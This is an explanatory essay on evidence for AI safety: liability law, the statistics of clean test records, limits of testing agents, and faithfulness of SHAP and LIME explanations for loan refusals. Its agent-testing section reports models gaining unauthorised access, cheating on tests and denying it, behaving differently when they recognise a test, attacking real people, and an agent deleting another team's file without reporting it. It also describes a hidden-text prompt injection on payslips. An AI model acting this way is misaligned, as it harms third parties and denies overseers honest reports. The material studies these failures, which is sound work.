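Supporters of prior proof should be careful about citing these cases. Rules modelled on those for medical devices would probably not have stopped the Medicare breach, because the agent was an internal system and not a product on the market. Only a requirement that applies during development, like the one Miotti proposes, would have covered the agent.

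Australia's plans combine both approaches. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. A government review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Observed harm has led a government to ask for more evidence in advance, as happened with drugs in 1962 and devices in 1976.

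Compulsory reporting alone would not help the self-employed woman whom the loan agent refused, because nothing in the bank's records marks her refusal as a mistake. OpenAI, by contrast, had logs in which its staff eventually recognised a break-in. A duty to report errors would help the woman only if the bank also had a duty to look for them, and that would already require affirmative evidence, although after launch.

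Irreversible harm poses a different problem. Druzin and colleagues argue that under the precautionary principle, states must act against a possible catastrophe from AI even while scientists disagree about how likely it is. Supporters of permissionless innovation can reply that caution can also do irreversible harm, as it would to the people in the region without eye specialists. That reply works when the two harms are of similar size, but not when one of them is human extinction, which would leave nobody to correct the policy.

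### How liability law can shift the burden

Courts can leave the burden of proof on the injured person and still make the manufacturer produce most of the evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products takes this approach for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, explicitly including software. Suppose a European clinic buys a new retinal screening program after that date, the program clears a patient who has retinal disease, and she loses part of her sight. She has to prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

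If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the program's record of her images. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that its product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction hurt her. Once she has established a defect, and if her injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

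A further presumption applies when the evidence is available but too technical. If proving her case is excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This helps her significantly in countries where courts normally require something close to certainty, but changes little where "more likely than not" is already enough.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, but it needs evidence to do so. A company with a trial like IDx's could show how often its program misses the disease and argue that a patient can't reasonably expect better, while a company that never ran a trial would have little evidence to offer. Liability can therefore reward prior testing without requiring it, though a firm that expects few patients to sue may still skip the trial.

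The directive also deals with two problems peculiar to AI. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if a software update under its control caused the defect. According to the directive's explanatory notes, or recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is hard to reconcile with another defence, which protects manufacturers if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer of language models might well rely on that defence, and courts will have to decide how far it applies.

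None of this helps the loan applicant, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, and its recitals state that purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about money an AI agent loses for a customer, and reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear such losses.

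Another European proposal might have helped her more. In 2022 the European Commission proposed rules to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, including in cases of discrimination. It withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports a parliamentary debate in October about bringing them back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act mostly regulates how companies build and use AI, and does not itself entitle a refused applicant to compensation. The exploding charger is also an easy case, because the harm is obvious to everyone in the house.

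### Data that could settle the argument

Existing records omit the people who went without a product and the errors nobody noticed. To count both, a regulator could phase in a new testing requirement, taking types of device in random order. For each type, it would record how many products reached clinics, how soon and at what price. Specialists would re-examine a random sample of patients to find cases the devices had missed. If the requirement prevented more missed diagnoses than its delays caused, it would be worth having, at least for devices like these.

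Lending would be cheaper to study. A group of banks could launch similar loan agents, half after a blind check of several hundred files and half after the bank's usual review. Six months later, outside loan officers would grade random files from every bank without knowing which group it was in. To learn about wrong refusals, the banks would also have to make small loans to a random sample of the applicants their agents had turned down and see who repaid. Some of those borrowers would default, which would hurt them as well as the bank. Supervised pilots could supply part of this evidence, but only if they include a comparison group. If the agents that passed the check made as many mistakes as the others, Thierer would have a good argument that the check was just an expense.

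## How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the bank's loan officers do a blind check of a random sample of 300 of the agent's files and find no mistakes. People who trust testing would let the agent carry on, while others would ask how often it could make mistakes and still produce 300 clean files. That can be calculated exactly under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement about testing AI agents is about whether those conditions hold.

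### The arithmetic of a clean record

If the agent gets a share *p* of cases wrong, and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An agent with a 5% error rate would have about one chance in five million of producing 300 clean files, while an agent with a 0.5% error rate would produce them 22% of the time. After 300 clean files, the bank can therefore rule out a 5% error rate but not a 0.5% one.

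The convention is to find the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 files this gives 0.99%, so the bank can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs 29,956 clean files. If the officers find one error, it needs about 47,400 files in total.

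"95% confidence" describes the test, not this agent. If the bank tested many agents that each made errors on 1% of files, fewer than one in twenty would process 300 files without an error. The chance that this agent's error rate is below 1% also depends on what the bank knew before the test.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good agents. An agent with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of passing. The bank might then retest until it gets a clean run, but almost any agent would eventually pass that way. A better test allows some errors from the start. To show an error rate below 2%, for example, the bank could check 1,000 files and accept up to 12 errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass about four times in five.

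### Long tasks and similar test cases

The bank should count each whole application as one trial, because that is what applicants care about. If errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each of the loan agent's 20 steps from 99% to 99.9% would raise its chance of getting them all right from 82% to 98%. At 50,000 applications a year, about 1,000 would still contain a mistake. Tests of single steps can also miss errors that arise between steps, such as when the agent reads a date correctly but attaches it to the wrong document.

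Suppose the bank writes 3,000 test conversations by inventing 300 situations and writing ten versions of each, with different names and wording. An agent that handles one version will probably handle the other nine, so these conversations provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. If the correlation within each group is 0.3 (0 means the results are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same), the bank must divide the total by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, which gives the equivalent of about 811 independent conversations. A clean record then supports an error rate below 0.37%, rather than the 0.1% it would support if all 3,000 were independent.

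The bank would normally estimate the correlation by checking whether errors cluster in particular groups. A clean record has no errors, so the bank has to get the figure from another source or make a cautious guess.

### Aircraft and self-driving cars

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before language models. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. On average, one copy would run for over a million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

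Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered whether engineers could remove bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to below 0.1% after the first six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find.

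Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and offered a rule of thumb. If a program has run without failure for some period, and nothing else is known about it, there is an even chance that it will fail before running that long again. By that rule, a program with 1,000 clean hours has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000, and its record gives very little assurance about the next million.

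The loan agent is easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli accepted that slow systems can be testable if engineers can run the tests much faster than real life. A system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each one in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. A real applicant may take a week to send a payslip, but a test can replay the whole exchange in minutes. Butler and Finelli also warned, however, that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing the answer.

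Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that engineers could now simulate very extensive tests. The doubt was now whether the simulation was accurate and whether the method of judging the answers could be trusted. They also complained that other writers credited them with a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, such as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. They thought the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

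Self-driving cars are the best-known modern example. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

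How much a clean record proves depends strongly on which type of failure is counted. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock found that a few million clean miles would be enough to test for injuries or crashes. A developer can therefore have good evidence about crashes long before it has any about deaths.

Engineers were still arguing about these figures in December 2025. Jones (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini as agreeing with RAND's conclusion if accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the car nor its use changes. Another passage in the post questions why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in under six months and 8.8 billion in 14 years.

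This is a good solution to the arithmetic problem, but a fleet that large is probably already carrying customers, so the evidence comes after launch. That suits people who would act on observed harm, but it does little for those who want proof before use.

### What earlier evidence can add

A bank usually has evidence beyond the test, such as how an earlier version of the agent performed. In Bayesian statistics, the bank uses this evidence to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate, and then updates these probabilities with the test results.

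In a simple version, the bank counts its earlier evidence as a number of clean trials. If it counts the earlier version's record as 20,000 clean trials, it needs only 9,956 new clean files to claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000. But if the vendor has since replaced the underlying model, the old record may be worth far less than 20,000 trials, and the bank can't tell from the new test how much less.

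A conclusion can also depend more on the prior than on the test results without anyone noticing. Suppose the bank considers two possibilities equally likely and rules out all others: the new version works properly and errs once in 100,000 cases, or the update broke something and it errs once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean files, the bank can be about 95% sure that the agent errs only once in 100,000 cases. Without the prior, the same files support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The difference comes from assuming that no fault of intermediate size exists. A fault that appears once in 5,000 cases would cause no errors in 3,000 files more than half the time.

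Littlewood and Strigini showed how strong such beliefs must be for critical software. To conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, an engineer must more or less believe it before the test starts. A developer's good record isn't enough to justify so strong a belief. If the developer's last five products all met their reliability targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is six in seven.

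Using prior evidence is still reasonable, and ignoring it would waste money. The bank should write the prior down before testing, explain where it came from, and report what the test would support without it. A supervisor who rejects the prior can still use the test result.

### Assumptions that agents break

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests so that outside experts can review them. They would halt development of high-risk systems when the justification is inadequate. Halting development would be a drastic response to doubts about a loan agent, but a similar list of assumptions would help the bank's reviewers.

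The test files must resemble the cases the agent will handle. Suppose 24 of the 300 clean files, or 8%, came from self-employed applicants. For that group, the bank can claim only that the error rate is below about 12%. If the true rate for the group is just under 12% and the agent makes no other mistakes, the overall error rate is below 1%. If an advertising campaign raised the share of self-employed applicants to 20%, the overall rate would exceed 2%. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict software's reliability in one setting from tests in another.

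Errors can be correlated in live use, as they can in a set of similar test conversations. If a large employer changes the layout of its payslips and the agent misreads the new layout, hundreds of employees may get wrong decisions in the same month. A random sample from the previous month would not reveal the problem.

The system must also stay the same. If the officers find one error in 29,956 files, the bank can leave the agent unchanged and check about 17,500 more, hoping to find no second error. Correcting the agent's instructions seems more sensible, but the earlier files would then be evidence about a version the bank no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. To be confident that it hasn't, someone has to run the corrected version for a long time without a failure.

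A clean record proves less if the people or programs checking for errors miss some. If the officers miss half of the agent's mistakes, the bound doubles, so 29,956 clean files support a rate below 2 in 10,000. If they read only the agent's own summary, checking more files won't help. A second AI model may share the agent's mistakes because the two were trained on similar text, or because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini explained that harder inputs can cause even programs built independently by different teams to fail in the same places.

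Even a large search can miss part of the record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It used an AI-assisted search to find test records in which a model might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 of them and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious, though this larger search could also have missed some.

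The agent's own account is a poor substitute for an independent judge. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Random sampling also gives no protection against someone who is looking for the one input that fails. An applicant might add white text to a payslip, invisible to a person, that instructs the agent to approve the loan. If the trick works once, other applicants can copy it, so a fault that affects one honest application in a million could affect hundreds of dishonest ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a competition from November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to make 26 models break their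 rules. They succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts overall, and in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model. At that lower rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### When a system can recognise a test

Finally, the agent must behave the same way in a test as in real use. Ordinary software can't tell the two apart unless someone programs it to, but language models can often do so from the text they receive.

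A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. Anthropic has inspected its models' internal states for signs that recognising a test changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical post, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the company's automated behaviour audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The post fairly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the error rate for the effect.

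A model can also mistake real targets for part of a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test with internet access, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model believed the situation was simulated.

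The bank can reduce the problem for its loan agent by testing on real files in the live software, so that nothing the model receives marks a case as a test. This is much easier for a loan refusal than for a cyberattack, which no one can safely test on real victims. Monitoring the agent in real use would also help, but may be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that tests of models before release indicate a weakening in several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

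### Repeated runs and cheating rates

The AISI incident also shows how much an agent's behaviour can vary on one task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. At the observed rate, a single run would have a 79% chance of looking clean, and five runs would have about a 31% chance of all looking clean. AISI had switched off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models, so the 21% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

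Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, or reach the stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

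The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. The results published in December 2026 range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two Google models released within a week of each other in November, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%. A bank therefore can't rely on evidence about AI agents in general, or even about one company's agents.

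The lowest figure, 0.8%, is encouraging, but it is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same score. If the bank's work resembled that one scenario, the bank would have a serious problem. Running the same scenarios more times would make the average more precise but wouldn't show how the model behaves in a new one.

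### What a bank can afford to establish

Suppose an officer needs 15 minutes to check a file properly and costs the bank $60 an hour. If every assumption holds, a claim with 95% confidence would cost roughly this much:

| Claimed error rate | Files needed with no errors | Files needed with one error | Officer hours with no errors | Cost with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 75 | $4,500 |
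| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,740 | 750 | $45,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,400 | 7,500 | $450,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 750,000 | $45 million |

Almost any bank could test for an error rate of 1%, and a bank with a large lending business could easily test for 1 in 1,000. These levels are useful if loan officers get 1 or 2 files in 100 wrong, and they are stricter than the thresholds in the IDx trial. If the bank wants the same assurance separately for ten groups of applicants, it needs about ten times as many files.

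An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is barely practical to test for. One officer would need about four years to check the decisions, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. A team of 50 could finish in a month, but if they wrongly marked 1 correct decision in 1,000 as an error, they would raise about 30 false alarms. Someone would have to review each one before the bank could call the record clean.

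Testing whole cases can't establish a failure rate of 1 in a million for work that people have to judge. It is even less useful for rare catastrophes. Showing that a system meets the illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues propose would take about 300,000 clean trials, each giving the system a realistic opportunity to cause the disaster.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to depend on such extreme reliability. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. A bank that wants a lower rate of wrong refusals than testing can prove could have a loan officer check every refusal against the original documents before the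 letter goes out.

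## Whether explanations added afterwards give a model's real reasons

A loan officer who rereads the file before each refusal can tell whether the refusal is right, but the letter to the applicant also has to state what caused it. If a lender's model is too complex to read like a scorecard, the lender often takes its reasons from feature attribution, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs after the fact.

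Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output. A model can have several faithful explanations, even if it uses only two factors.

### How Shapley values divide the blame

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. In lending, the factors are the team, and the "earnings" are the gap between the refused applicant's score and that of a comparison applicant, called the baseline. The method starts with the baseline applicant and switches the factors to the refused applicant's values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the score. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so each factor's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

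*φᵢ* = Σ over *S* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and *S* is any set of factors that leaves out factor *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's score for a hypothetical person with the refused applicant's values for the factors in *S* and the baseline person's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*.

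Suppose a model refuses people only if they have both high credit utilisation and a short credit file, and it refuses an applicant who has both. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, so there is one unit of blame to divide.

| Baseline applicant | If utilisation switches first | If the file switches first | Blame on utilisation | Blame on the short file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long file | The file completes the refusal | Utilisation completes the refusal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
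| High utilisation, long file | The file causes the refusal | The file causes the refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Low utilisation, short file | Utilisation causes the refusal | Utilisation causes the refusal | 1 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, and only the person she is compared with changes.

One response is to average over many baselines. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a method that compares each refused applicant with a set of people who passed. If half of those people resemble the first row, 40% the second and 10% the third, the method attributes 65% of the refusal to the short file. If the last two shares were swapped, it would attribute 35% to the short file. A lender that attracts more young customers with short files and low balances could therefore give a different main reason for the same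 refusal by the same model.

Even twenty factors can be combined in about a million ways, so programs such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) use shortcuts that usually give approximate results. They typically start from an average score and show how much each factor raised or lowered it. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under European data protection law, includes a SHAP chart for a refused borrower. The chart starts at 0.7, the average score for "good credit", and shows how each factor contributed to the borrower's final score of 0.32.

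Some of the mixtures describe people who could not exist, such as someone with no credit cards and a large card balance. Switching related factors together as a group prevents impossible combinations within that group, but not between groups. Part of an attribution may therefore depend on how the model treats impossible applicants.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses cases closer to the applicant's own. It makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the closest copies the most influence. The weights in that sum are the explanation. If her credit utilisation is 95% and the model's limit is 60%, the model may refuse every nearby copy. LIME would then give every factor a weight of zero, even though her utilisation is over the limit.

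A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give the example of a Mr Smith who would have received his loan if he had earned 10,000 euros more. An applicant with high card balances and a short credit file has two counterfactuals if fixing either problem would have been enough. She can pay down her cards this year but can't make her credit file five years older, so the first is much more useful to her.

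### Testing the tools on real credit files

There is a good case for using these tools. Exact Shapley values always add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the baseline score, so they are accurate about the model's arithmetic. Two employees who use the same method, settings and baseline will get the same answer, apart from small sampling differences in some programs, whereas two loan officers could easily disagree about why they turned someone down. The tools also let lenders use models that predict default better, which should mean they refuse fewer people who would have repaid.

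The most relevant test comes from the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and others. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) used American credit bureau records to build models that predict serious trouble with credit card debt. The simpler models, including a logistic regression (a weighted sum much like a scorecard), used 44 factors. The complex models, a neural network and a large collection of decision trees, used 652.

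The researchers drew 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five software companies then named four factors behind each refusal, and the researchers did the same with free versions of SHAP and LIME. Nobody knew the true reasons, so the study tested the named factors in two indirect ways.

In the first test, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on the four named factors. If those factors caused the refusal, the model should usually refuse the similar applicant too. In the second, they changed the four factors, generally in the applicant's favour, and checked whether the model would approve the application. They repeated both tests with four factors chosen at random.

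| How the four factors were chosen | Look-alikes approved, complex models | Refusals reversed, complex models | Look-alikes approved, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest pushes towards refusal | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

SHAP did very well on the complex models in the first test, while LIME was barely better than chance. How a lender uses SHAP also matters a lot. Two of the tools ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could name a factor that had helped the applicant. With those tools, the model approved 15% to 24% of the look-alikes.

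A tool could pass the first test by naming a factor closely related to the true one, because people who match on one factor tend to match on related ones. The second test partly addresses this weakness. Blattner and colleagues also changed the factors most closely correlated with the named ones, and for the SHAP tools in the table's first row, changing the named factors always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the correlated ones. These tools therefore did better than picking closely correlated factors, although that doesn't prove they found the most important factors.

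Even the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals by the complex models. Many of these applicants were far above the 10% limit, and four factors out of 652 seldom affect the result much. Some companies also tried to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year, and they had the same problem. For the decision-tree model, their suggestions worked for 36% of applicants on average. One tool reached 98%, but its suggestions required an average of 235 changes per applicant.

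The researchers could not check how actual letters described the factors, because the credit bureau required them to hide many of the factors' names. A lender could identify the right four factors and still describe them misleadingly.

### Disagreement between methods

Two good tools often give different reasons for the same refusal. Among the tools in the first row of the table, any two shared an average of 1.8 of their four factors for the complex models, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Sorting the factors into 14 broad categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, raised the average for the complex models to about 2.3. So some of the disagreement was about which of several similar measures to name, and a refusal letter would usually merge those.

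Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 21 had often seen explanation methods contradict each other. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

The researchers also compared six explanation methods on several datasets, including one of 1,000 German loan applicants described by 20 factors. The methods disagreed more about these applicants than about criminal defendants described by seven factors, and they tended to disagree as much or more when the models were more complex. In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either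 used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Explanations that disagree can both be right, because the methods measure different things. Some measure the effect of a small change to the applicant's data, while others compare the applicant with a distant baseline. The results are consistent with this, since certain pairs of methods agreed strongly with each other and hardly at all with the rest. But a lender must still choose one explanation for the refusal letter and has no principled way to do it.

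*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which includes work done at one of the companies in the FinRegLab study, proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This would make refusal letters more consistent, but it would make them more truthful only if the methods agreed on the factors the model actually used.

Explanations can also disagree when a lender retrains its model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors had fairly stable ranks, while the ranks of others varied a good deal. According to the study, lenders should not rely on a factor in refusal letters if its high rank is unstable.

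*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose two measures of card debt carry almost the same information. One version of the model relies mainly on the first, and a retrained version, equally accurate, relies mainly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to both versions has to change between them, unless it leaves the two measures unranked. When factors are correlated like this, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

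The theorem is less damaging to refusal letters than it sounds. The law requires the lender to give the factors scored by the model it actually used, and the reasons might well have been different with another model. The lender can also avoid ranking the two measures by calling both "card debt" in the letter.

### What an attribution cannot predict

Applicants will read a refusal letter as advice, so if it names credit utilisation, they will expect lower utilisation to help. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that feature attributions can't guarantee even that lower utilisation would help.

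Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's average score. It is linear if, in a model where factors don't interact, each factor's attribution depends on that factor alone. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and tries to tell two kinds of model apart, such as models where raising a factor raises the score and models where it lowers the score. For each kind, the researchers took that person's success rate on the model where they do worst. These two rates can't add up to more than 100%, the total a coin toss would achieve.

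For example, suppose an applicant's credit utilisation is 80% and the baseline's is 30%. In one model, predicted risk rises steadily between the two, by 10 points in total. In another, it rises by 15 points as utilisation goes from 30% to 70%, then falls steadily by 5 points between 70% and 80%. Utilisation gets an attribution of 10 points in both models. If the applicant cut her utilisation to 75%, her predicted risk would fall in the first model and rise in the second.

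The theorem applies to any type of model flexible enough to take such shapes, including ordinary neural networks. This worst-case result doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten small neural networks on each of several datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions could show if slightly raising or lowering a factor would increase the output. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing. LIME and other methods that look only at inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better.

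This seems to contradict the FinRegLab study, where SHAP clearly performed best on complex models. But FinRegLab tested only the four strongest factors for each refusal and made larger changes, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested small changes to both strong and weak factors. Neither result settles the matter for every lender, but together they suggest that SHAP is fairly good at finding the factors that matter most and poor at predicting what a small change would do.

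A lender can avoid the problem in two ways. It can build the model so that a worse value of a factor never lowers the predicted risk, as one company in the FinRegLab study did for most of its factors. It can also skip the attribution, change the factor and rerun the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in ten factors, provided its output can't change too abruptly. The check would never flag an irrelevant factor and would detect a relevant one more than 90% of the time. That many runs should take seconds for a typical credit model.

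### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can work for a company debugging its own model but are unsuitable for a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant, because the bank has too much freedom to choose among them. The company wants the most accurate explanation it can get, while the bank also has to consider how its letter would look in court.

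The bank builds the model and chooses the explanation method, its settings and often the baseline data. In one demonstration, researchers applied four methods to a single model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave a large share of the influence to the first of 12 factors, while another method gave the most to the ninth. A bank could report whichever of these answers it preferred without lying. A model's owner can also make an explanation hide a factor that the model uses.

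Bordt and colleagues rightly conclude that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, but some reasons are still false. If a model never receives an applicant's postcode, the postcode cannot be a reason for refusing her, whatever baseline the bank chooses. The bank can choose only among factors the model uses, but it may still be able to leave an embarrassing one out of a list of four.

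They also doubt that testing explanations would help. At best, an examiner could check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly. This is a strong argument for giving auditors access to the model, but a weaker one against explanations, because the applicant can't test the model and has only the letter.

### Which reasons belong in the letter

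Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal letters, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related factors, uses Shapley values to compare the refused applicant with an approved one, and selects the groups with the largest shares as the reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines whether the purpose of the letters justifies these choices.

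They favour using someone close to the approval limit as the baseline. The letter is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant, and comparing her with someone who was only just approved shows most directly where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published example used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every factor. An applicant compared with that profile might be told about weaknesses that many approved customers share.

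Reasons are harder to assign when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving history and utilisation 2 points each, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit bureau had reported the applicant's utilisation wrongly, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

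The lender could instead rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, but that rule fails in the opposite case. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule to replace Shapley values. A lender could at least test factors in pairs as well as individually, which would reveal both kinds of case.

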